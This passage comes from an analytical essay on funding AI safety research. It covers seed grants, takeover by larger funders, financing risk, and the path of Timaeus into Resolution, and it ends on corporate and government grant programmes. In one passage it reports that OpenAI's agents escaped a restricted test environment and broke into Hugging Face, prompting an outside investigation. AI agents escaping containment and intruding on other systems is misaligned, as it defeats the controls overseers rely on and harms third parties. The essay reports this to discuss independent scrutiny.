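A successful pilot can be useful even if nobody expands it, for example by producing a paper or software that other people use. Suppose each successful pilot without a takeover is still worth $500,000, and half of that value would have existed anyway. This adds $0.5 million to the fund's return at h = 60 per cent and almost $0.9 million at h = 30 per cent, where more pilots are left without a larger funder. The fund now comes out slightly ahead even at the lower rate.

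The risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose one grant in 100 leads to harm that would not have happened otherwise, such as a botched campaign that turns officials against a sound policy. The table shows how the fund's net result changes.

| What the calculation includes | Net result at h = 60% | Net result at h = 30% | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers only | +$3.2 million | −$0.55 million | 34% |
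| Also $500,000 for each success without a takeover | +$3.7 million | +$0.3 million | 27% |
| Also one project that does $1 million of harm | +$2.7 million | −$0.7 million | 36% |
| The same, but with $5 million of harm | −$1.3 million | −$4.7 million | 72% |

One harmful project matters this much because good outcomes are so rare. Even at h = 60 per cent, the 100 grants produce the equivalent of only 1.5 expanded projects that would not otherwise have existed. A single project that does as much harm as an expanded project does good cancels two-thirds of that benefit.

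The option argument fails here because the buyer of an option can lose only the price paid, while a seed funder can lose the grant and also make the world worse. The larger funder may catch a harmful project in review before it grows, but if it also misjudges the project, its funding multiplies the harm.

### Relying on a few large successes

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains the reasoning behind such portfolios with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. The first is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder that cares only about the expected result should value them equally.

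Coefficient Giving argues from the history of philanthropy that risky grants often do better than safe ones. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment mostly avoided it. One such success could make up for a great many failures. But these examples were picked because they worked, and nobody has a list of the equally bold grants that failed. Without that list, the examples show how large N can be but are little help in estimating p.

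Coefficient Giving's successes also differ from the typical seed grant. In 2017 it began funding the laboratory of David Baker, whose use of machine learning to design proteins later helped him win a Nobel Prize. The method was unproven, but Baker was already a leader in his field and the grants were large. Coefficient Giving says that it looks for people with strong track records because past performance predicts future results. A fund that makes first grants to unknown people often has no such record to judge. Success in funding established researchers with unproven ideas therefore doesn't show that grants to unknown people will succeed.

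Coefficient Giving also admits that its estimates are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, and gives this as a practical reason to sometimes prefer safer grants. It lists risky grants that have not succeeded so far, including research on using modified genes to stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

EA Funds expects the returns on its new fund's grants to follow a power law, in which outcomes become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. If each tenfold increase in value made an outcome 16 times as rare, for example, the best 1 per cent of grants would produce nearly half of all the value, and the median grant would be worth less than a third of the average. EA Funds offers the power law as a general expectation about early-stage work. Testing it would require valuing hundreds of grants, and informed people can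 disagree widely about the value of just one, as they did over the paperclip game.

### Why a few dozen grants prove little

If a fund's success depends on rare events, its early record is mostly luck. Suppose that 3 per cent of one fund's grants lead to a takeover, as in the example with h = 60 per cent, and that a second fund chooses half as well, so its rate is 1.5 per cent. If each makes 40 grants, the better fund has a 30 per cent chance of seeing no takeovers, and the weaker one has a 55 per cent chance. The better fund will be ahead, rather than tied or behind, only about half the time.

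Telling these two funds apart would take about 1,500 grants from each, using a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. LTFF made little more than half that number in nine years, under several managers. Even 1,500 is too few, because the calculation treats all takeovers as equally valuable. Under a power law, one very large success could be worth more than all the others combined, and most samples of 40 grants would not contain it.

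Professional investors also find it hard to recognise the best projects early. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, with William Kerr, studied one large and successful American venture capital firm whose partners had scored each deal when they first invested. These scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with how well the companies later did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Nearly 60 per cent of the investments returned less than the firm had put in. However, the scores covered only companies the firm had decided to back, so the partners may have been much better at rejecting hopeless companies than at ranking promising ones.

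A funder can learn faster from outcomes that are more common than takeovers, such as whether grantees did the work they promised and whether the results were any good. Coefficient Giving has its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and tracks the forecasts. After 40 grants, a small fund could learn quite a lot about whether its grantees deliver, but it would know much less about whether it had backed anything important.

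### Paying in stages

Venture capital firms rarely give a startup all the money it needs at once. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examines how investors staged their funding in a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often when those companies had few physical assets, spent heavily on research, or had a market value well above the book value of their assets. Outsiders struggle to tell whether such companies are spending their money well. Investors gathered information periodically and kept the option to stop funding companies that were unlikely to go public.

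Most AI safety projects have few physical assets and consist largely of research, so by the same reasoning their funders should pay in short stages. But each stage requires another decision, and small funds can't justify many decisions on a $40,000 grant. They usually make a single seed payment, and a different organisation then decides what happens next.

Paying in stages also exposes a project to what venture investors call financing risk, the chance that a sound project runs out of money because no later investors are available when it needs them. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models how this happens even when every investor behaves rationally.

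In one set of illustrative figures from *Financing Risk and Innovation*, a startup needs 100 units of money each period to continue. Each time, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding a buyer, a 20 per cent chance of failing, and a 30 per cent chance of needing another 100 to try again. A buyer pays 300 if investors are willing to keep funding the startup, but only 100 if they are not, because a startup with no other source of money has to accept a low offer. Funding conditions stay the same from one period to the next 80 per cent of the time, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. With these figures, the paper's formula gives the startup a net value of about 23 when money is plentiful and about −35 when it is scarce.

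The same startup can raise money in good times but not in bad times, when investors refuse because they expect other investors to refuse, and they turn out to be right. This affects companies of middling strength, since very strong ones still get money in bad times and very weak ones never get it.

An investor could protect the startup by committing the money for both periods at the start. But contracts usually can't distinguish a project that has failed from one that has hit a shortage of funds, and founders like to keep going, so if the project fails in the first period, the founder will spend the second payment anyway. With the figures above, this adds about 18 units to the expected cost. The cost rises with the chance of failure, so the most experimental projects are the most expensive to protect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant with a refinery for a new biofuel. An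 investor can fund the coal plant in full because the technology is familiar, but the refinery needs pilot tests first and has to raise money again after each one.

An investor with enough money for a second round solves the problem only by committing it in advance. Otherwise, the investor will reassess the startup when that round comes, see that other investors have withdrawn, and withdraw too. Only an investor who could fund the startup indefinitely wouldn't need to commit in advance.

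The same trade-off appears in the invented grant portfolio. Suppose h is 30 per cent because many projects run out of money before a larger funder decides. The fund could double every grant to $86,000 to give its grantees more runway. Even if this raised h to 60 per cent, the fund would spend $8.6 million for a return of $7.5 million. It would do much better to hold back the second $43,000 and give it only to the five successful pilots. It would then spend about $4.5 million, and with the same rise in h, the return would exceed the cost by about $3 million. The fund would have to keep some money in reserve and review each pilot before the first payment runs out.

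Financing risk also affects how to judge grants from years when money was plentiful. In an earlier study, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed startups that got their first venture capital between 1984 and 2004. Those that started in boom times were more likely to fail. But among the companies that went public, those from boom times had higher valuations and more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often. Investors seem to have used the easy money to try bolder projects. A high failure rate among LTFF's 2022 grants would therefore not prove that the fund had lowered its standards. But if the grants were bolder, they should also have produced some unusually large successes. If they didn't, lower standards would be the more likely explanation.

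### How grants differ from investments

A venture capital firm owns part of each company it backs, so when one succeeds, the firm and its investors get their money back many times over and can invest it again. A grantmaker gets no money back from a success. When Coefficient Giving began supporting ChinaTalk, the two regrantors who had given it $38,000 had no return to spend on the next project. In the worked example, the fund that produced $7.5 million worth of good has spent all of its $4.3 million and must ask donors for more. Those donors may have only a few dozen grants to judge it by, so even a good seed fund can run out of money.

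Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropists are, if anything, better suited to risky bets than investors because they don't need financial returns. They can therefore support work that may be worth a great deal to the world but earn its funder nothing. But investors also use financial returns to learn which bets worked. A safety project has no sale price or stock market valuation that would reveal N, and a takeover by a larger funder is a poor substitute because it shows only that one funder approved.

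Large funders also don't compete for good projects as investors do. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume there are always enough investors to fund every worthwhile project, because they want to show that financing risk can arise without an overall shortage of money. They prove that, in a simpler version of their model, expecting later investors to stay away isn't enough to stop a sound project, because the founder can offer today's investor a larger share of the company and later investors will see that the project is still worth backing. Their full model produces financing risk only because this expectation also lowers what a buyer will pay today. A charity has no shares to offer, and AI safety has only a few large funders, so a good project can fail because one foundation has no time to read its application or doesn't fund that kind of work.

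Their model is too pessimistic for grants in one respect. They assume that a company without funding closes and is worth nothing. But when a research project closes, its published results remain available to anyone, and its staff can use what they learned in their next jobs.

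## How a large philanthropic funder takes over a project

Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, went through every stage that Zhang's theory describes. In the summer of 2023, its founders had a plan for six months of research and no money for it. In 2026, Timaeus merged into a larger nonprofit, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026), whose regrantors made the first grant, presents this history as a case for early giving. Most of Manifund's figures match the funders' and recipients' records.

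| Date | Funder | Manifund's figure | Funder's or recipient's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 | $143,200 |
| Autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 | $426,000, plus $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants |
| January 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $1.5 million | $1,557,000 in two grants |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million | Not in the January 2025 record |
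| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |

Jaan Tallinn provided the autumn 2023 money through two separate programmes with different evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists its own grant and a smaller one from Lightspeed Grants. For 2025, Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants totalling about $1.5 million, which Manifund seems to have counted as one. The $2 million may be among the grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish. Manifund left such grants out of its table of funders because it did not know their total.

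### What each funder could see

The founders wanted to test a new method called developmental interpretability. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, and the founders proposed to do this by watching its internal structure form during training. They expected the structure to form in distinct steps, which they hoped to detect with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. In their proposal, which Manifund published, they promised papers and, within six months, a clear idea of whether the method was viable.

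Readers of the proposal could judge it by its research plan, a recent summit with about 140 online and 40 in-person participants, and the dozens of papers that one of the founders, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, had published in related fields. There was little evidence yet that the method would work on realistic networks.

The regrantor Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, had mentored another founder, Jesse Hoogland, in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, so he knew more than he could have learned from the proposal. Manifund's Richardson (2025) argues in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that regranting works best when it draws on this kind of private knowledge. According to Manifund, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. A fourth regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, also contributed.

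The founders had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made its grant that autumn. The six months were not yet over, so its evaluators could not have known how the test would turn out. They could see that the team now looked more like an organisation, since it had helped run a four-day workshop in September and announced its launch and its first research assistants in October. They could also read the regrantors' reasons on Manifund's website, as well as some papers. But according to Timaeus (2024), the first two papers on its list were mostly or entirely complete before the launch, so the seed grant can have paid for only part of that work.

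By February 2024, Timaeus and its collaborators could estimate their main measure, the local learning coefficient, in simple networks with up to 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The coefficient measures roughly how far those numbers can change before the network behaves differently. The researchers had also found hidden stages in the training of a small language model. These stages were not always as abrupt as the original idea suggested, but the team had become much more confident in the method. Timaeus paid its six team members well below the usual rates in the field and had enough money to last until October.

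These results did not bring in much money at first. In mid-2024, Timaeus posted an appeal on Manifund, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, asking for $670,000 for eight months of work, and received $80,680, about one month's worth. By then it had raised about $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and had enough money to last until 1 January 2025.

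Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made its two recorded grants that same January. It had much more evidence to judge by than the earlier funders. Timaeus (2025) reported that it had applied its measurements to networks with billions of parameters, which removed the team's main doubt about whether the method was practical. A leading machine-learning conference had singled out one of Timaeus's papers, and the group was working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI safety research body.

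In its brief explanation of the grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that Timaeus's work might explain how a network's training data and design determine its behaviour in new situations. It said this could help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It did not mention the earlier funders, so outsiders cannot tell how much their support influenced its decision.

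Zhang's theory describes one handover, from a seed funder to a large one, but Timaeus needed several funders in between. Manifund's funding was for six months of research, and Coefficient Giving's recorded grants came 17 months after that funding. Without the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the other funders, Timaeus might have closed before producing most of the results that Coefficient Giving could use to evaluate it.

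The main change in 2026 was the people involved. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution. He had helped develop the standard method of training AI models on human feedback while at OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of his colleagues from AISI's alignment team, which had run a £30 million grant programme called the Alignment Project, joined him. The plan was also new. Resolution intends to automate much of its research. Its founders thought this had only recently become possible, because AI systems had become so much better at programming and mathematics.

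### What a seed grant can show

Finished work is the best evidence a seed grant can produce, because a later funder can have an independent expert check it. Timaeus, for example, published papers and released software that lets other researchers take the same measurements. But a six-month grant may end before a paper gets through peer review, and the founders need to start raising money well before then.

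A seed grant also shows whether the founders can run an organisation. A good mathematician may be unable to hire people, keep to a budget or drop a failing project, and a proposal won't show this. Timaeus grew from four people with a budget of $145,000 to eight people with about $2.5 million for 2025. The regrantors' grants almost exactly matched that initial budget, so they tested how the founders would manage with very little money.

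Timaeus completed none of the four projects proposed in its 2024 appeal as planned, according to Hoogland's final report, posted in August 2026. It did not build the detector for hidden behaviours or start the study of how very long prompts can defeat a model's safety training. The other two projects turned into different papers. Hoogland explained that the group had received only part of the money and had changed its priorities as it learned more. A funder should look at more than whether a group delivered what it promised, because it may reasonably prefer a group that changes its plan after finding something better. But the report appeared more than a year after the funded work had stopped, too late to inform any of Coefficient Giving's decisions about Timaeus.

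A third kind of evidence is a respected grantmaker's published reasons for a grant, which the next funder can read on the day of the grant. According to Manifund (2025), public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that the early public support had played a significant role. Such comments are more useful when they give the next funder new information, such as a mentor's account of how a founder works, than when they only note that other good people are donating.

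### Information and imitation

When several grantmakers fund a project, they may have judged it separately or followed the first one's judgement. Suppose that one project in five is good, and that a careful grantmaker funds 60 per cent of the good projects and 15 per cent of the others. A project funded by one such grantmaker has a 50 per cent chance of being good. If three of them judge it separately and all fund it, the chance rises to 94 per cent. If the second and third follow the first, the chance stays at 50 per cent, even though the project has the same three funders.

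The first grants to Timaeus fall somewhere between these cases. According to Manifund, Hubinger's endorsement led Weinberg and Kidd to contribute, though they may also have had their own reasons. Relying on him was sensible if he knew the founders better than they did. A later funder would be mistaken only if it treated the regrantors' support as independent judgments. It would also want to know that Hubinger was advising Timaeus by the time it launched.

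The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure can give one person's opinion a lot of weight. In the 2023 round, six evaluators each estimated how valuable more money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then let them take turns directing money to the projects they rated highest. This favours a project that one evaluator is excited about over one that all six find acceptable. One evaluator who trusted Hubinger's comments could therefore have made a large difference. The fund published the grant amounts but not the evaluators' reasons, so it is unclear whether this happened.

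Some of Timaeus's funders also shared a donor, Tallinn, who paid for both autumn grants and gave about $760,000 to LTFF in the same round.

When Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, contributed to the 2024 appeal, he discouraged other donors from simply copying him. He praised how well the team worked together and how much it had produced, but said he had not evaluated the research in depth and asked others not to defer to him on it. Readers could therefore treat his donation as evidence about the team, but would have to look elsewhere for evidence about the mathematics. He was sceptical of this type of theory because similar ones had explained less than researchers had hoped. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office.

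The appeal fell 88 per cent short of its target despite Gleave's support and the earlier grants, so other donors did not simply follow earlier funders. Funders can also make the opposite mistake, which Manifund calls "funder chicken", where each holds back in the hope that another will pay.

An early grant sometimes helps just by getting a project noticed. In 2024 the researcher Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update his survey of AI safety research, and two regrantors quickly gave him $9,000. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then learned of the project from Manifund's forum post. Manifund now says that this led Coefficient Giving to "fund the rest", but Richardson wrote earlier that Coefficient Giving gave $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000. Coefficient Giving also made its own judgement about which parts to fund, and declined to pay for a polished version for policymakers.

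### Three smaller first grants

In October 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. The grant let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. According to Manifund (2026), Eleos carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

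Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", meaning that it came just when he needed it, but he might still have founded Eleos without it, perhaps later, after taking a job. Macroscopic and Longview could have learned little from five weeks of research, so they were probably judging Long's reputation and what he did in the following year.

ChinaTalk's newsletter had 26,000 subscribers when Becker and Hubinger began funding it in 2023 and 51,000 by early 2025. A later funder could check this growth without relying on anyone's opinion. Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving have supported it since. Becker thought other philanthropists had stayed away partly because they lacked expertise on China and partly for political reasons. If he was right, the first grants may have made the subject seem less risky to fund.

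Becker wrote that ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, had been hoping to support the work through subscriptions alone, and the grants let him spend less time on paid consulting. Richardson says that ChinaTalk "continued on the strong trajectory" it was already on in 2023. This suggests that it would have survived without the grants but grown more slowly, though neither Manifund nor Richardson reports what Schneider thinks would have happened.

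The interpretability project Neuronpedia received its first grant, of $2,500, in July 2023. It began as a game but had become a very different product by the time LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants funded it. It is now a set of tools for examining the inside of language models, which researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use.

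Manifund does not report what Neuronpedia's founder thinks would have happened without the grant. The grant was too small to pay for much programming, so its main value may have been encouragement and the attention of other regrantors. A separate $25,000 grant may have mattered more. It paid for six months of work by Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who later collaborated with Neuronpedia on widely used tools. Manifund does not say how much each later funder gave, so it is unclear whether any of them became the main supporter or several small funders shared the cost.

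### Coefficient Giving's reasons for moving faster

Coefficient Giving has to find good uses for a rapidly growing budget. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also draws on more donors than it used to. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much by that point in 2025.

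The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants says the funder is rushing mainly because AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may arrive as well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

Part of the growth comes from existing grantees, whom Coefficient Giving encourages to make bigger plans, with more computing power and salaries high enough to attract the best people. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The grant to Epoch is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. Once Coefficient Giving is a project's main supporter, its later grants can therefore be much larger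 than the one that began the takeover. But it expects to keep turning down good proposals to focus on the most important ones, so a project that does well with seed funding may still not receive a larger grant.

When Coefficient Giving is very confident in a team, it now wants to "bet big from the start". Its main example is Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the $160 million the funder's largest technical AI safety grant yet. Resolution says that six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant, about two weeks longer than LTFF typically took for grants thousands of times smaller. Small funders are therefore clearly faster mainly for founders who have little to show a large funder, like those of Timaeus in 2023.

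Faster decisions may also encourage funders to copy each other. A grantmaker with less time and only one colleague to convince may rely more on an applicant's reputation or previous funders. Coefficient Giving says it removed steps especially for grants that were clearly good enough, but an applicant's fame can make the case for a grant look clearer than it is.

About a third of the $160 million grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, which gives the funder some protection against a mistake. This resembles the staged payments that venture capital firms make, except that the same funder has set aside the money for both stages. The conditions test whether Resolution can grow but not whether its research works, and its founders acknowledge that all their approaches could fail.

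Very large grants can also lead projects to merge. Resolution's founders wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million and expected this to be easier for one large organisation than for several small ones. They also had scientific reasons for merging, such as wanting researchers from different areas to talk every day, and were concerned about the cost of the security that AI companies might demand before sharing their best models. But the merger ended Timaeus's independence. Resolution plans to give its research directors considerable freedom, although they will all report to Irving. It may also compete with smaller groups for experienced researchers, who are already scarce, but the grant includes a small budget for regranting to such groups.

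### Did the 2023 grant lead to the 2026 one?

Manifund calculates a 53-fold return on the 2023 donations to Timaeus, a figure that "Who gets the credit and who should pay" examines. The calculation assigns 20 per cent of Resolution's grant to Timaeus, a share that Manifund calls conservative but gives no basis for. The calculation does not show whether the first grant caused any of the later funding.

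Three of Resolution's seven founders came from AISI and four from Timaeus. When Coefficient Giving announced the grant, it described Resolution as a new organisation led by Irving and did not mention Timaeus. Irving had the experience and reputation to start a large research organisation with other partners, and Coefficient Giving was looking for ambitious projects to fund. He might therefore have raised a similar amount if Timaeus had never existed.

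Timaeus would also probably have existed without Manifund. Timaeus says it began planning in June 2023, two months before the regrants, and its founders had already applied for the money they received that autumn. Richardson, writing for Manifund, thought it "probable" that the later funding would have come anyway. Hoogland makes a more limited claim, that the regrants let the team start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". He was in a good position to know that. He also believes the regrants helped persuade later funders, but that is a guess about other people's reasons.

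A delay of a few months could still have mattered. Resolution's founders say that working together across AISI and Timaeus was one of the main reasons for the merger, and this collaboration depended on Timaeus having something to offer. But the collaboration was under way by early 2025, more than a year before Resolution launched in June 2026, so there was plenty of time to make up for a late start. Even if the grant had no effect on the $160 million, it could have been well worth $143,200 for the earlier research alone.

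## Takeover by AI companies, governments and investors

Zhang hoped that AI companies, and perhaps one day governments, would also take over some projects that small funds had started. He did not mention investors, but they have since begun to back safety groups too.

A foundation usually takes over a project by giving the organisation more money. Companies and governments can instead hire the organisation's best researcher, or use its published method without paying anyone. Investors do fund organisations, but only those they expect to earn revenue. A takeover may therefore expand an organisation, advance one person's career or spread an idea, and each kind can involve some loss for the field.

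| Form of takeover | What grows | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| A company funds outside work | The project, while the company stays interested | Freedom to criticise the company |
| A company or government hires the researcher | One person's resources and influence | An independent voice, and sometimes the original project |
| A company adopts the method | The idea | Income for the people who developed it |
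| A government runs a grant programme | The number of people working on a problem | Speed, and projects outside the programme's scope |
| A government builds an institute | Expertise inside government | The institute's work, if its staff leave |
| An investor buys a share | The part of the organisation that can sell something | Research that has no buyer |

Some of these takeovers leave no larger organisation behind, so a count of seed-funded groups that grew would miss them.

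### Grants from AI companies

OpenAI began funding outside safety research on a large scale in December 2023, when *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) announced a $10 million programme backed by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The programme was named after OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could get $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in AI safety.

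The programme's main interests included interpretability and "weak-to-strong generalization", the question of how a weaker supervisor, such as a human, can train a stronger AI system. Its smallest standard grant was two and a half times LTFF's average, so it could more easily expand a project than start one. It funded Neuronpedia after Manifund's regrantors had provided the first $2,500, the order Zhang's theory predicts.

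Applications closed on 18 February 2024. Three months later, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, whose two leaders had resigned that week, as Fortune (2024) reported. Grantees who hoped for a second grant had lost the team behind the programme. A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20 per cent of its computing power. At least one large outside grant went ahead in 2024, when OpenAI's nonprofit paid the University of California, Berkeley $950,000 for superalignment research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

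Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors in late 2023, and it had more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that the charity managing the fund had announced in June 2025 that the charity was closing. The fund survived and made further grants. LTFF had already complained in late 2024 that company and government grant schemes were often short-lived and often had high minimum grants. A project that depends on one of them may therefore soon need another funder to take over.

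OpenAI made its next large contribution in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money would fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved and would not affect how they chose them.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger source of funding. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported in March that the foundation would give away $1 billion over the next year, mostly for other causes, such as health. Its AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the programme's head, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He also promised $25 billion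 for resilience and health together, with no end date. Only the model safety part of the programme closely matches the work of groups like Timaeus.

The OpenAI Foundation has little record in this field. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and nearly all of that went to community organisations. Its grantmaking has since sped up. In December 2026, the Chinese news site TMTPost reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

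### When a company takes the idea or the person

A method can spread without anyone taking over the organisation behind it. In January 2024 the regrantor Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants for a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manifund calls the resulting WMDP benchmark the standard test of such knowledge in research on "unlearning", the attempt to remove dangerous information from AI models.

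A company can run these questions on its own models without funding or contacting the students. An adopted method may therefore be the cheapest kind of success for a seed funder, since no one has to raise millions of dollars to expand it. But the people who make a free test earn nothing from it, and someone still has to pay to replace questions that go out of date.

Companies also bring in researchers through temporary posts. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a growing number of fellowships, including programmes at Google and DeepMind that place people on research teams for several months. A fellow who stays on gains access to models and computing power that few nonprofits can offer. If the fellow was working alone on a seed-funded project, that project may end even though the grant has launched a successful career.

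### Company money and independence

LTFF argues that AI companies' influence on safety research makes it harder for independent researchers to raise concerns. The companies pay for a large share of technical work through their own safety teams. Researchers who hope to work for a company may also avoid criticising it, even if they have never taken its money, so turning down its grants would not solve this problem.

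The companies can reply that much safety research needs resources only they have. OpenAI points out that outsiders often cannot do work that depends on its most advanced models and large amounts of computing power. A safety method also does little good until somebody applies it to the AI systems people use, and a researcher inside the company that runs those systems is better placed to make that happen.

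Resolution's founders accepted part of this argument, acknowledging that joining an AI company would have given them easier access to models and a view of how training was going. They stayed outside because they wanted to be able to warn people if they found only obstacles to making advanced AI safe ("We might need to yell"). They also thought the companies had concentrated on too few approaches, most of them experimental, and that urgent work there would pull the founders away from theory.

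OpenAI agrees with them about theoretical research, at least in principle. Its announcement says companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of research, and that outsiders should explore ideas that do not fit any company's plans. A seed fund therefore has little reason to prefer a company as the eventual funder of mathematical work like that of Timaeus.

Checking the companies' own models is harder because the investigators need both access to the models and independence from the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Redwood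 had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

In this case the company supplied the access, while a philanthropic funder supported one of the investigators. Redwood did not need OpenAI's money to stay open, which made it easier to report bad news. But the investigators still needed OpenAI's permission for access, and anyone who hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften their criticism. Removing that pressure as well would take a legal right of access, which only a government can create.

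Money from AI fortunes blurs the distinction between company funding and philanthropy. TNW argues that the budget for scrutinising AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies, so a fall in their share prices could shrink the budget just as the need for scrutiny grows. This is a serious concern for new donors who have not yet sold their shares, but less so for the OpenAI Foundation, whose planned $1 billion is about 0.6 per cent of the $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights that it held at the end of 2025. Even if those holdings lost half their value, the foundation could afford the same grants, provided it could sell enough of its holdings.

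The foundation's larger problem is its conflict of interest. Zaremba wants to support independent institutions that evaluate AI models, and OpenAI's models would be among the most important to evaluate. A damaging finding could reduce the value of the foundation's main asset and embarrass the company it controls. The foundation could reduce this conflict by giving evaluators several years of funding in advance and letting someone else choose them, much as OpenAI did with its contribution to the Alignment Project.

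### The Alignment Project

Britain's AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the project had £15 million in initial funding. The first partners included two British public research funders, Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered free computing. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute joined later. Total funding had reached £27 million by the first awards in February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth.

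The competition was much tougher than at LTFF. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI picked 101 for a second stage and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, less than 8 per cent of all applications, whereas LTFF had funded 30 per cent in its busiest year. Nearly seven months passed between the programme's launch and the awards, longer than Timaeus's first research plan was supposed to take.

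Successful applicants could receive £50,000 to £1 million, computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers. The three projects that AISI chose to feature all have prominent leaders:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
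- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

Some of the other 57 projects may have started with small grants, but these three suggest that the programme brings established researchers from other subjects into AI safety. Zhang had in mind a takeover, in which a larger funder expands a project that a seed fund has already tested. The programme may be a good use of public money, but it does not give most seed-funded projects a larger funder.

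A philanthropic funder of young projects has also contributed to a government programme, whereas in the theory, governments take over what such funders start. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which had supported both Timaeus and Neuronpedia, joined the government programme, the Alignment Project, as a partner.

### From a small grant to a government post

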